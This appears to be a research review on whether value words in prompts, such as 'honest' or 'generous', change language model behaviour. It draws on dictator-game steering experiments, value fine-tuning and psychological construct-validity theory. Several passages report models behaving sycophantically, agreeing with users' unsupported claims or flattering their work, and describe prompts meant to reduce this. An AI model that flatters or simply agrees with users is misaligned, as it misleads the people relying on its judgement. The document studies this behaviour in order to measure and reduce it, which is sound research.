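This is some evidence that "generous" and "prosocial" have similar effects, but almost any word of praise might lead to more giving than a word like "selfish". The paper gives no average for each adjective, so we can't tell from it whether "prosocial" increases giving more than "generous". The two variations in the task's wording also replaced "selfish" with "egoistic", so they changed two things at once.

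#### Why "generous" leads to an equal split

The word "generous" brought the average share Llama gave away only to about half, though a generous person could easily give away most of the money. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Grok, Gemini and a larger Llama model often gave away most of the money without any instruction to be generous, so half isn't a limit for language models in general.

The answer format may partly explain this, because the model had to reply with only a whole number and couldn't first reason about what generosity requires. "50" might be the most likely number after a request to divide $100, even when the prompt includes the word "generous".

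Llama might also be applying a reasonable standard, since half is more than people usually give. Or it might treat "generous" as little more than "not selfish", in which case the word would change the split only if the model would otherwise keep most of the money.

One way to distinguish fairness from generosity is to change the value of the money the model gives away. Suppose the model has $100 and every dollar it gives becomes $4 for the other player. If it gives $20, both players end up with $80, so a fair player would give $20 and a generous player would give more. If each dollar shrinks to 25 cents instead, an equal outcome requires giving $80. Zhang and colleagues used both versions of the game, but only to test changes to the model's internal activity, not to compare adjectives.

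#### Features behind the difference

To find what changed inside Llama, Zhang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. These are networks that break a model's internal activity down into a large number of "features", only a few of which are active at once. For each of nine pairs of prompts, the researchers calculated how strongly each feature distinguished the generous version from the selfish one:

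A_i = (h_generous − h_selfish) · d_i

Here h is the model's activity at the end of the prompt, and d_i is the direction of feature i. A positive score means that the generous prompt pushes the activity further in that direction than the selfish one. The researchers kept features that scored near the top of their layer, with the same sign, for all nine pairs. From these they selected 2,048, or 0.024% of all features. Most were in the model's middle layers.

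Some of the nine pairs used "prosocial" or "egoistic", and the researchers selected only features common to the different adjectives. The method therefore can't show how much each adjective has in common with the others, because it discards any feature that responds to "generous" but not to "prosocial". Those discarded features would be the most useful for telling whether the two words invoke different concepts.

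The researchers interpreted each feature by the output tokens it makes more likely, then used a keyword list to sort the features related to dividing money into two groups. In 67.4% of cases, the tokens were associated with self-interest, such as "zero" and "minimal", and in the other 32.6% with fairness, such as "split" and "equal". The analysis couldn't have found generosity because it had no category for it. The fairness keywords also include "50", but a feature that makes "50" more likely might just help the model write its answer.

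#### Changing the features directly

A feature can differ between two prompts without affecting the outcome, so Zhang and colleagues kept the generous prompt but set the activity of selected features to the levels recorded under the selfish prompt. Doing this for 328 features that were relatively active in reasoning tasks, such as school maths problems, reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Doing it for 327 features that were more active in simpler tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, reduced giving by only 1.0 point. A random set of the other candidate features reduced it by 0.6 points.

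They then combined the 655 features from both groups into a steering vector f, a direction they could add to the model's activity while it answered a prompt with no adjective:

h′ = h + αf

The number α sets the strength of the change. Negative values moved the amount towards zero, while positive values moved it towards an equal split. The researchers built f from a prompt that itself produced roughly equal splits, so there was little reason to expect f to push the model any further. The result is therefore weak evidence that f represents fairness more than generosity.

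The vector also changed the model's behaviour in other games. In a trust game, the model decides how much to invest with another player, who may return some of the money. It invested 16.4% without steering, 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1. Positive steering also increased its contributions to a shared fund.

The ultimatum game is more informative about which concept is involved. One player proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. Positive steering made the model offer more as the proposer, which fits both generosity and fairness. It also made the model set a higher minimum offer as the responder, which a player who cares about fairness might well do but a generous player would have less reason to do.

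A simpler possibility is that the vector makes the model choose larger numbers. In all these games, a more generous or fairer answer is a higher number, including when the answer is a minimum acceptable offer. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with three arithmetic puzzles and found that steering hardly changed the answers. That rules out a crude effect on every number the model writes. But each puzzle has a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and these may have been too strongly favoured for steering to change. A stricter test would use a question with no correct answer and nobody to share with, such as how many pages of a 100-page book to read today.

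### Rewriting descriptions as actions or constraints

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, reworded whole sentences about values and used them to fine-tune three models (train them further, changing their parameters) rather than as value prompts. The training questions came from 594 descriptions of Schwartz's ten values. For each value, they trained a copy of the model to give that value's descriptions the lowest rating, 1 out of 6, and to rate the other values as before.

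They then tested whether the training affected judgements about Reddit posts in which people ask if they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had labelled each post with the value most at stake, the verdict that someone who holds this value strongly would reach, and the verdict of someone who holds it weakly. The possible verdicts were "in the wrong", "not in the wrong" and "neutral". The researchers measured the effect of training as a gain:

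gain = change in P(weak verdict) − change in P(strong verdict) + ½ × change in P(remaining verdict)

P is the probability that the model assigns to a verdict. A positive gain means the training worked as intended. For example, moving 7.3 percentage points of probability from the strong verdict to the weak one would produce a gain of about 14.6.

Training against conformity produced no positive gain in any of the three models. Nie and colleagues suspected that the descriptions were the cause. About three-quarters of the conformity descriptions contained words of constraint, such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", whereas descriptions of most other values more often contained words of action, such as "choose" and "pursue". The word lists exaggerate this contrast, because the constraint list includes "conformity" itself and the action list includes "help" and "achieve", which are part of the meaning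 of benevolence and achievement.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity descriptions as actions. For three values where training had worked, they did the reverse, rewriting actions as constraints or statements that something is important. They then retrained the models. The table gives the gain before and after rewriting for three of the four values.

| Value | Rewritten as | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
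|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Actions | −3.58 → +3.55 | −2.39 → +2.81 | −3.04 → +2.03 |
| Benevolence | Constraints | +3.48 → −0.57 | +9.04 → +1.32 | +13.98 → +10.36 |
| Universalism | Constraints | +3.62 → −0.22 | +8.17 → +2.16 | +14.55 → −11.76 |

The gain for self-direction was also smaller after rewriting in all three models. Every change was therefore in the direction Nie and colleagues predicted, which would be unlikely by chance.

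The effect sizes are less reliable. Training against the rewritten universalism descriptions moved verdicts towards universalism in Qwen3 8B, but not in the other two models. Training is partly random, and the researchers trained each model only once for each set of descriptions. Their significance tests account for differences between posts, but not for differences between training runs.

The conformity result for Falcon3 7B also depends on giving the remaining verdict half credit. Without that credit, the gain before rewriting was +1.69 instead of −3.58. The difference implies that training made the remaining verdict about 10.5 percentage points less likely. It is therefore unclear whether the original descriptions pushed Falcon's judgements the wrong way.

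#### Did the rewrites keep the same meaning?

If the rewrites changed the meaning, the different results might have little to do with wording. Nie and colleagues give an example from self-direction in which "Establishing my own goals in education" became "Clear personal goals in education". The rewrite lost much of the independence that self-direction stands for, because a teacher, rather than the speaker, could have set those goals.

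Conformity is even harder to rewrite as action, because it mainly means restraint. GPT-4o's instructions were to keep the same value but prefer concrete behaviour over restraint, deference and compliance. They also suggested describing something the speaker organises, protects or contributes to. A sentence about protecting people or contributing to a group could easily be closer to security or benevolence than to conformity.

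Two people checked GPT-4o's labels for 290 of the Reddit posts, but Nie and colleagues don't describe a similar check of the rewritten descriptions. A simple check would be to remove the value labels, mix the original and rewritten sentences, and ask people which of the ten values each sentence expresses. If they recognised conformity less often in the rewrites, at least part of the effect could come from training against a different value.

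Even if the meaning stayed the same, statements about actions could work better in this experiment because the Reddit posts are about what people did. Training a model to reject "I do this" may affect its judgement of such acts more than training it to reject "this is important to me". For value prompts, the study is at most a hint that lists of behaviours and statements of priorities could have different effects. A prompt does not change the model's parameters, so the model may use a description in a prompt quite differently from one it was trained to reject.

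### Rewording an instruction to judge independently

In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) came closer to testing different wordings of one value in a prompt. They measured sycophancy in nine open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. One of their prompts added an instruction to the user's message to judge independently instead of following the user's view. They later tried two other versions of this prompt. One asked the model to evaluate the matter independently, even if that meant disagreeing, and the other asked it not to "just validate my view" and to give an "honest assessment".

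The original instruction made models 19.6 percentage points less likely to agree with unsupported statements, and the reworded versions made them 18.2 points less likely on average. When other Reddit users had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the original made models 4.2 points less likely to side with the poster, and the reworded versions made them 2.9 points less likely on average. All the effects were in the same direction, and the average effects of the reworded versions were close to those of the original.

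That average may hide a difference between the two new versions, however. If one had reduced agreement by 30 points and the other by 6.4, the average would still be 18.2, but independence and honesty would have had very different effects. The check also used only some of the statements and posts, and the researchers give no margins of error for it, so even the 1.3-point gap for Reddit posts might be noise.

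Developers are most likely to ask whether replacing a value word with a near-synonym, such as "honest" with "truthful", in a frontier model's system prompt changes its behaviour. None of these studies tests this directly. Huang and colleagues tested strong models of their time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, but kept the value word fixed. Zhang and colleagues changed the word, but only in a model with 8 billion parameters.

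### Why the results differ

Across these studies, changing the frame had little effect, changing the adjective had more and changing the full description had the most. But the studies also used different models, tasks and measures, and any of these differences could have produced that order.

Rewording the frame probably had small effects partly because the models had other information about the value. Huang and colleagues supplied a definition and examples of the value, then offered four actions, one of which fitted it, so the wording of the frame could make little difference to the choice. In the dictator game, by contrast, the model had only the word "generous" and had to work out what a generous amount would be. Testing this explanation would require rewording the frame both with and without a definition in the same model, which neither study did.

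The amount of variation also depends on the measure. Without an assigned value, the same ten models had a coefficient of variation of 9.3% on the PVQ but only 2.5% when choosing actions in scenarios. The choice of models can't explain that gap, but the changes to the answer scale might, as might the difference between rating a statement and choosing an action.

Model size could also matter, since the largest wording effects come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In *SyPS*, the 70-billion-parameter model was the least sensitive on average to changes in the user's message. But models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters differed widely from one another, so size isn't the only factor. Training also differs between model families, and comparing a few models can't separate its effect from that of size.

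These differences do not show whether the value word matters more than the frame. A direct test could put four honesty words into each of four frames and run all sixteen system prompts on the same model and scenarios. If "honest" led to more criticism than "truthful" in every frame, the word would be the likely cause. If it did so only after "You are", the effect would depend on the combination. With 20 scenarios and five runs of each, the test would need 1,600 replies per model, compared with the 75,000 queries in Huang and colleagues' evaluation of assigned values.

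## Testing whether a prompt changes the value it names

When a developer adds "You are honest" to a system prompt and the assistant starts disclosing more of its omissions, the developer knows that the prompt had an effect but not whether it made the assistant more honest. Honesty is a construct, which nobody can observe directly. Psychologists have long had this problem with traits such as anxiety. Most of their theory concerns measures, such as questionnaires, but much of it also applies to manipulations, such as prompts.

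### A network of expected relations

An employer can check a dexterity test against how well the people hired do the job. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, were concerned with tests that have no such standard to check against. An anxiety test can be compared with sweaty palms, tense behaviour or a psychiatrist's diagnosis, but each of these may be as fallible as the test. They proposed working out what else should be true if the test measures anxiety, and then checking whether it is. They called the set of expected relations, among constructs and between constructs and observations, a nomological network.

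In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. This would fit a test of either anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate at 0.45 with how tense the students' friends say they are, 0.55 with how much their thinking is impaired by painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores have almost no relation to social class or career aims, which counts against ambition. Cronbach and Meehl would now be fairly confident that the test measures anxiety, but they describe a construct as "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

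For an honesty prompt, the network might include predictions that the assistant will admit that it skipped chapters, say when it doesn't know a fact, and correct a user who credits it with someone else's work. It might also include a prediction that the prompt won't change how the assistant converts a recipe to metric units. If one of these predictions fails, the prompt, the measure or the researcher's idea of honesty could be at fault, and researchers can't tell which from the failure alone.

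Researchers also have to agree on the network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Similarly, if a prompt stops an assistant from making false statements but not from misleading people with true ones, researchers will disagree about whether it works.

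Cronbach and Meehl's discussion of coaching applies to value prompts. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and also improves their schoolwork, the test is measuring a real change in ability. If only the score rises, the test is a poor measure of ability. A value prompt is like coaching that raises only the score if the model rates itself as more honest but still flatters every novelist about their work.

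They also wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is instead of declaring it valid or invalid. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a creative laboratory task, a tentative lower limit for the share that reflects creativity is 36%. That share is then between 36% and 84%.

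### Separating the trait from the method

Every score depends partly on the trait and partly on how the researcher measures it. To separate the two, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) recommends measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. In one example, which uses data from the 1930s, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty, among other traits, and a word-association test scored the same traits.

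| | Courtesy (classmates) | Honesty (classmates) | Courtesy (word test) | Honesty (word test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy (classmates) | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty (classmates) | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy (word test) | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty (word test) | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well each measure agrees with itself. Campbell and Fiske had four criteria for the other figures:

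1. Two methods of measuring the same trait should give clearly correlated results.
2. That correlation should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses.

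Meeting the first criterion is convergent evidence, and meeting the other three is discriminant evidence. The honesty scores do badly. The two measures of honesty correlate at only 0.12, which is lower than the correlation of classmates' honesty ratings with courtesy on the word test (0.14) or with their own ratings of courtesy (0.74). Classmates probably had one overall impression of each child and used it for every trait. The word test was also unreliable, but that can't fully explain the low correlation between the honesty measures, because measures with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.38 could still correlate at up to √(0.80 × 0.38), or about 0.55.

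In psychology, the jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they have the same name, like the two honesty scores. The jangle fallacy is assuming that two things are different because they have different names, like the classmates' ratings of honesty and courtesy.

Both mistakes are easy to make with value prompts. A researcher commits the jingle fallacy by treating a model's self-rated honesty and its disclosure of skipped chapters as interchangeable because both are called honesty. A developer commits the jangle fallacy by reporting that a prompt improved candour, integrity and transparency when a judge model based all three scores on one general impression.

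### Whether the attribute has to exist

Correlations can fit a network for the wrong reason. Among schoolchildren of different ages, shoe size correlates with reading, vocabulary and arithmetic because all four increase with age, but shoe size does not measure reading. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a simpler and stricter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They argue that existing theory focuses too much on correlation and meaning, and too little on what exists and what causes what.

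This standard is hard for a language model to meet, because a model might have no single attribute of honesty, only separate habits of admitting uncertainty, avoiding flattery and disclosing mistakes. A prompt could strengthen all three, and the results would fit the network for honesty, but there would be no underlying honesty for the prompt to change. A developer might not care, as long as the habits extended to untested situations. But a common cause would be one reason to expect them to extend.

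### From measures to manipulations

With a measure, the attribute should cause the score. A value prompt adds a step, since the prompt should change the attribute, which should then change the behaviour. An experiment can show that the prompt changed the behaviour without showing whether it did so by changing the attribute.

In 1979, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell distinguished four kinds of validity in experiments, a distinction that separates this problem from others. Lin (2027) applies the four kinds to language models in *From Prompts to Constructs*. The table gives an example of each for an honesty prompt.

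| Kind of validity | Question about "You are honest" |
|---|---|
| Internal | Did the prompt raise disclosure, or did the provider update the model between runs? |
| Statistical conclusion | Is the rise larger than sampling noise? |
| Construct (of causes and effects) | Did the prompt increase honesty, and does disclosure reflect honesty? |
| External | Does the effect also occur with other wordings, tasks and models? |

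An experiment can do well on one kind of validity and badly on another. Suppose psychologists studying fear tell half of their participants, chosen at random, to expect an electric shock. Any difference in behaviour between the two groups must be due to the threat or chance. But the threat might make people angry as well as afraid, and random assignment doesn't show which emotion changed their behaviour.

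#### Information equivalence

*Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) describes a common problem with such experiments. Suppose researchers want to know whether people are less willing to attack a country because it is a democracy. They describe a hypothetical country as "a democracy" to half of the respondents and as "not a democracy" to the rest. But the label also changes where people think the country is. If they picture somewhere in Europe, they might oppose an attack for reasons unrelated to democracy.

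The experiment isolates the effect of democracy only if both descriptions leave people with the same beliefs about everything else in the background:

P(background beliefs | "a democracy") = P(background beliefs | "not a democracy")

Dafoe and colleagues call this condition information equivalence. It is broader than programmatic equivalence, the assumption that "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" bring the same programmes to mind. Researchers can try to achieve information equivalence by stating the background, for example by telling everyone that the country is in Africa. According to a summary of their work, this reduces the imbalance in beliefs about the stated details and closely related ones, but not in more distantly related beliefs.

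Language models also make assumptions about details the prompt leaves out. Lin describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a model simulated shoppers. When a product's price was $8 instead of $5, the model seemed to assume that competitors' prices and past prices also differed. As a result, it was at first more willing to buy as the price rose. Stating competitors' prices in the prompt drew too much attention to them. Telling the model about the experiment's design produced a plausible demand curve, but a shopper who knows about a pricing experiment may not behave like an ordinary shopper.

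Value words could also imply things about the situation. "You are honest" might suggest that an earlier version of the assistant lied to users, or that somebody is about to test it. "You are truthful" might suggest a courtroom. Adding the same details about the user and the task to both prompts should reduce these differences, but it can't remove them all.

### Lin's framework and its main objection

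Lin's "dual-validity framework" combines the theory of measures with the theory of experiments, because researchers often treat a model's output as both a measurement and the result of a manipulation. Under the framework, stronger claims require more evidence. Researchers who use a model only as a tool, for example to classify text, mainly need to show that it is accurate and reliable. If they describe the model itself as honest, they need evidence that the word fits its pattern of behaviour. To claim that a prompted model simulates honest people, they also need to show that its output matches human data and that the match still holds when the prompt is reworded. The strongest claim, that the model helps to explain how honesty works in people, requires evidence about the processes that produce its answers.

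Lin's main objection to using prompts as manipulations is that they can change the output without engaging the construct being studied. For example, a researcher studying social pressure might write "Everyone agrees with X" and then ask for the model's opinion. People conform partly because they want to belong and fear losing status, but a model that agrees more often after this prompt may only be continuing the text in a way that often follows such sentences.

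This is a strong objection to using the prompt to learn about human conformity, but its implications for a developer who wants an honest assistant are less clear. Every prompt works by changing token probabilities, so that alone can't be a sign of failure. A narrow effect would be a better sign. If "You are honest" added phrases like "to be frank" but didn't make the assistant disclose that it had skipped chapters, association with the word would be enough to explain the effect. That explanation becomes less convincing as the effect spreads to situations that share little vocabulary with the prompt.

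It can also be unclear whether a prompt worked as intended. Lin cites a simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter orders participants to give a "learner" what they believe are electric shocks. Models told to be highly agreeable stopped obeying much earlier than models with no personality prompt, and many stopped before the learner showed any distress. The prompt had the opposite of its intended effect if being agreeable means going along with requests, but it may have worked well if being agreeable means caring about other people.

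Lin also identifies a trade-off in how much detail a prompt gives. If the task is vague, the model may respond to something the researcher didn't intend, but if it is detailed, the answers may reflect only how well the model follows instructions. For example, if a prompt lists "admit when you skip a chapter", the model might do so, but this would provide almost no evidence about its concept of honesty.

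### Comparing effect profiles

An effect profile lists the changes a prompt causes across several outcomes. The following figures are invented and show the percentage-point change in how often an assistant's replies meet standards for honesty, kindness and caution.

| Prompt | Honesty | Kindness | Caution | Cosine similarity with "honest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "honest" | 20 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| "truthful" | 18 | 1 | 6 | 0.996 |
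| "sincere" | 9 | 14 | 2 | 0.63 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two profiles point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two profiles' lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (|a| × |b|)

For "honest" and "truthful", the sum is 20 × 18 + 2 × 1 + 5 × 6 = 392. The lengths are √(20² + 2² + 5²) = 20.7 and √(18² + 1² + 6²) = 19.0, so the similarity is 392 / (20.7 × 19.0), or 0.996.

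These results support treating "honest" and "truthful" as interchangeable for this assistant and these outcomes. They also suggest that "sincere" has a different effect, since it raises kindness more than it raises honesty. If each rate came from 200 independent answers, chance could easily explain the 2-point gap in honesty between "honest" and "truthful", but would be unlikely to explain the 12-point gap in kindness between "honest" and "sincere".

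Cosine similarity ignores the size of the effects. A prompt with a tenth of the effect of "honest" on every outcome would have a similarity of 1 with "honest". Cosine similarity also tends to be high when all the outcomes are desirable. A prompt that improved every outcome by 10 points would have a similarity of 0.75 with "honest". The 0.63 for "sincere" is therefore lower than the similarity a vague request to do better might produce.

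Even a similarity of 0.996 doesn't prove that "honest" and "truthful" work through the concept of honesty. Suppose the researcher also tries "careful" and gets (19, 2, 7), because an assistant that checks its work notices the skipped chapters and mentions them. The similarity between "careful" and "honest" is 0.994, so all three words might work by making the assistant more careful. The agreement between "honest" and "truthful" is evidence that they have a similar effect, but it doesn't establish which concept produces that effect.

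The measured similarity between two words also depends on which outcomes the researcher includes. If the researcher adds a fourth outcome, avoiding statements that are true but misleading, "honest" might improve it by 25 points and "truthful" by only 5. The similarity between the two words would then fall from 0.996 to 0.81. To separate honesty from carefulness, the researcher could also test whether an assistant admits a mistake when it has found all its mistakes but has a reason to hide one, since carefulness alone would not be enough to make it do so.

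### A preregistered test of eight manipulations

A researcher who sees the results first can usually find a reason why each change fits the intended construct. Preregistration prevents this by fixing the predictions in advance. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, preregistered tests of eight prompt manipulations. They had analysed how people phrase requests for advice in a collection of 16,447 real prompts, found six underlying dimensions, and named each after its dominant features. One was "density", roughly the number of requirements per word. To test the names, they edited prompts to match them and checked whether the scores moved as expected.

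They froze their predictions before any edited prompts existed. A separate model then wrote the edits, producing 180 pairs of original and edited prompts, and it saw only plain descriptions of the constructs. Each manipulation had three criteria:

- **Direction:** the target score moves the way the researchers predicted.
- **Off-target movement:** no other score moves further than the target.
- **Bounds:** the other scores stay within a limit set in advance.

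Twenty of the 24 criteria held. Six of the eight manipulations passed, with effects on the target of 1.0 to 4.6 standard deviations. For example, padding a prompt with filler lowered its density score by 2.12 but its self-disclosure score by only 0.11. Scoring the same prompts again, even at a temperature of zero, shifted the scores by 0.03 to 0.14 on average, so scoring noise can't explain the main effects.

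One of the failures came from a flawed manipulation. The researchers added short requirements to make prompts denser, but this also added words, so density, which is a ratio, hardly changed. They called the test invalid and later preregistered two new density manipulations, padding and compressing, which both passed. That was a reasonable repair, but the total of 20 out of 24 includes these two, which they added after an earlier one had failed.

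The other failure showed that a score was misnamed. Baek and colleagues had named it for soft, unsettled requirements, so they expected it to rise when they made a user sound undecided. The edits did make the prompts vaguer, but the score fell by 0.79. Making requirements more precise also lowered it, and a measure of softness couldn't fall in both cases. The researchers now suspect that it measures a mixture of precise and vague requirements in the same prompt, as when someone asks for a laptop that is "under $800" and also "something nice", but they say they haven't tested this.

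An edit can also change its target slightly more than another dimension without showing that the two are distinct. Adding personal background raised self-disclosure by 0.84 and lowered density by 0.78, but the 0.06 difference in size was smaller than the noise, so this edit couldn't distinguish the two dimensions. Padding could distinguish them because it changed one far more than the other.

Baek and colleagues edited users' requests and scored the edited text, so their results don't show how a value prompt affects a model's replies. The three criteria would still work for testing such a prompt. In the invented example, a researcher could predict that honesty will rise, that neither kindness nor caution will change more than honesty does, and that neither will change by more than 7 points. "Honest" and "truthful" would meet all three criteria, while "sincere" would meet only the first.

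### Applying Campbell and Fiske's test to personas

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, applied Campbell and Fiske's approach to models playing personas. They measured six traits, including respectfulness, productiveness and creative imagination, in three ways. Each of four models rated its persona on a questionnaire, chose between actions in everyday scenarios, and wrote free-form answers that another model scored. The personas came from 75 well-known people and fictional characters, and from 200 conversations in WildChat and LMSYS, two collections of real chats.

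The researchers used the first three of Campbell and Fiske's criteria. All three held in 68% of tests for the well-known personas, 75% for WildChat and 63% for LMSYS. For the well-known personas, different measures of the same trait correlated at an average of 0.73, and 99% of tests met the first criterion. Most tests that failed therefore did so because the measures didn't adequately distinguish one trait from another.

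Results varied widely between traits, which the averages don't show. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test in all three datasets. For the well-known personas, measurements of creative imagination by different methods were more strongly related to each other than to measurements of other traits by the same method in only 18% of tests. A model can thus have a distinct pattern for one trait and not for another, so success with an honesty prompt would be little evidence that a creativity prompt works.

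These results are much better than those for the schoolchildren, but the methods were less independent. Classmates and a word test are different sources, whereas here the same model filled in the questionnaire, chose the actions and wrote the answers. It might have applied the same stereotype of a respectful person in all three. The separation between traits makes a general tendency to give high scores an unlikely explanation, but the model could still have a separate stereotype for each trait. Zhang, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that shared habits of the model could inflate the agreement.

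Their test also evaluates measures more than manipulations. The personas already differed on all six traits, and the researchers checked whether the three methods detected the same differences. To test a prompt for respectfulness, they would have to change only that trait in the persona, then check whether the other five stayed the same.

### When a check rewards repeated vocabulary

Experimenters often include a manipulation check, a measurement of whether the manipulation changed what it was supposed to change. This check can be too easy to pass. When Zhang, Tan and colleagues put a well-known persona's traits directly in the prompt, the model's self-ratings correlated at 0.95 with public ratings of the persona. When the prompt contained only dialogue, the correlation was about 0.30. The higher correlation may show little more than the model's ability to copy a description onto a questionnaire.

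The same problem can affect free text. Abbo and Belpaeme had a 13-billion-parameter model continue 1,000 dialogues, with and without a request to align its response with a named value. A classifier then checked for each of Schwartz's ten values twice, first in the last two turns of the original dialogue and then in the last turn together with the model's reply. For each value, they calculated

S = gains + retained − losses − 0.5 × neutral

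A dialogue is a gain if the value was absent before the reply and present after it, and a loss if the reverse. It is retained if the value was present both times and neutral if it was absent both times. S was rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged over the ten values. Naming the value raised the average from 0.57 to 0.83.

The score rose for every value, by between 0.10 for conformity and 0.46 for self-direction. The classifier found the value in about 55% of cases without the request and 82% with it. A model could produce this large effect in at least two ways. If a user is worried about a grieving friend and the prompt names tradition, the model could suggest cooking the dish that the friend's family always shares after a funeral. It could also write "Tradition teaches us that everything will be okay", which uses the word but offers nothing traditional.

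A classifier that responds to vocabulary would give both replies credit. Abbo and Belpaeme didn't test for this, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from repeated words. Their classifier had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of only 0.66 on its own test set. Random errors would tend to hide an effect, but a bias toward replies containing the value's name could produce a false one. They also didn't measure whether a prompt for one value raised the scores for the other nine, so the experiment provides no discriminant evidence.

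Researchers could estimate the effect of vocabulary by adding a prompt that tells the model to mention the value but not act on it. If this prompt raised the score from 0.57 to 0.80, vocabulary alone could explain most of the original increase. Researchers could also delete the value's name and related words before scoring the replies. This might remove some real evidence, since praising a tradition is one way to express the value. A low score after deletion would therefore be harder to interpret than a high one.

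Telling the judge to ignore such phrases, as Han and colleagues did, is easier, but it only works if the judge follows the instruction. Scoring what the assistant does avoids much of the problem. If the score depends on whether the assistant's summary of the edited novel mentions the skipped chapters, writing "I value honesty" in the summary doesn't raise it.

### Whether human constructs apply to models

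All of these tests assume that a word like "honesty" or "anxiety" can sensibly describe a model. Lin doubts this for many human constructs. A model may agree with "I worry about the future", but human anxiety involves experiencing time, having a lasting self and having a body that can be harmed. Nobody has established that current models have these things. There is also statistical evidence that human constructs fit models poorly. Models' answers to personality questionnaires often don't group into the traits found in people, and some models have agreed both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts.

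One reply is to claim less, as Ye and colleagues do by treating a model's constructs only as patterns in its responses. But Borsboom and colleagues require, among other things, that a construct cause the responses, and a pattern in the responses can't do that. Such a pattern is closer to what Cronbach and Meehl call an inductive summary, a label for a group of related behaviours. The label is still useful if it predicts behaviour nobody has observed yet. Ye and colleagues also recognise the separate problem of construct equivalence, or whether a term means the same for models as for people.

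Lin proposes developing "computational analogs" that keep a construct's role in a theory but not its human mechanism. For example, the analog of conscientiousness might be well-structured replies that keep to a goal, without assuming self-discipline. This seems easier for honesty than for anxiety if researchers can tell what a system believes, because Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty requires only that the system report its beliefs accurately.

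Psychologists don't always meet these standards either. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. That is a good reason not to treat human questionnaires as a gold standard, but it isn't evidence that they work on models.

Another reply is that researchers have used the wrong human constructs. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared broad personality traits with intentions about a specific behaviour. A broad item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while a specific one is about whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. They tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the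 models' stated intentions had an average correlation of 0.40 with their behaviour on the first three tasks, similar to the figure for people. The broad traits had almost no relation to behaviour.

The average of 0.40 excludes implicit bias, and including it lowers the average to 0.25. Models gave more stereotyped answers in runs where they had stated a stronger intention to avoid bias, which Kocielnik and colleagues consider consistent with research on people who try to suppress a bias. The models could also see their earlier answers and might have just kept their later behaviour consistent with them. When the task was in a separate conversation, the relationship disappeared for sycophancy but remained for some other behaviours.

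This suggests that whether a human construct applies may depend on the behaviour as well as the model. The researchers also gave the models personas, which is close to what many value prompts do. The personas made the models' descriptions of themselves more consistent across conversations, but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions.

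## Which other values and traits a value prompt changes

A model can score higher on a value just by repeating the prompt's vocabulary. Schwartz's theory allows a harder test because it also predicts changes in values that the prompt doesn't mention. If a prompt invokes a human value, the values next to it on the circle should also rise, and those on the opposite side should fall. For a prompt about power, the theory predicts the following:

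| Steps from power | Values | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power | Largest rise |
| 1 | Achievement, security | Rise |
| 2 | Hedonism, conformity | Small rise |
| 3 | Stimulation, tradition | Small fall |
| 4 | Self-direction, benevolence | Fall |
| 5 | Universalism | Largest fall |

Security and conformity are the most informative entries. A prompt that merely made the model sound selfish would probably raise power, achievement and hedonism and lower benevolence and universalism, but there is no reason to expect it to raise security, which includes social order, or conformity, which includes good manners.

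Centring the scores makes some of the predicted fall automatic. The 57-item PVQ has three items for each of nineteen values. If a prompt raised one value by 3 points and left the rest unchanged, the overall average would rise by 3/19, or 0.16, and every other centred score would drop by 0.16. A fall in universalism therefore supports the prediction only if it is larger than the fall in the values between universalism and the prompted value.

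### The circle in questionnaire answers

Rozen and colleagues gave the 57-item PVQ to six models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. They ran each of five kinds of prompt 300 times at each of two temperatures. The Value Anchor prompts described a person who holds one value, which varied between runs. Other prompts gave the model a name, demographic details or a short character sketch it had written earlier. A basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions.
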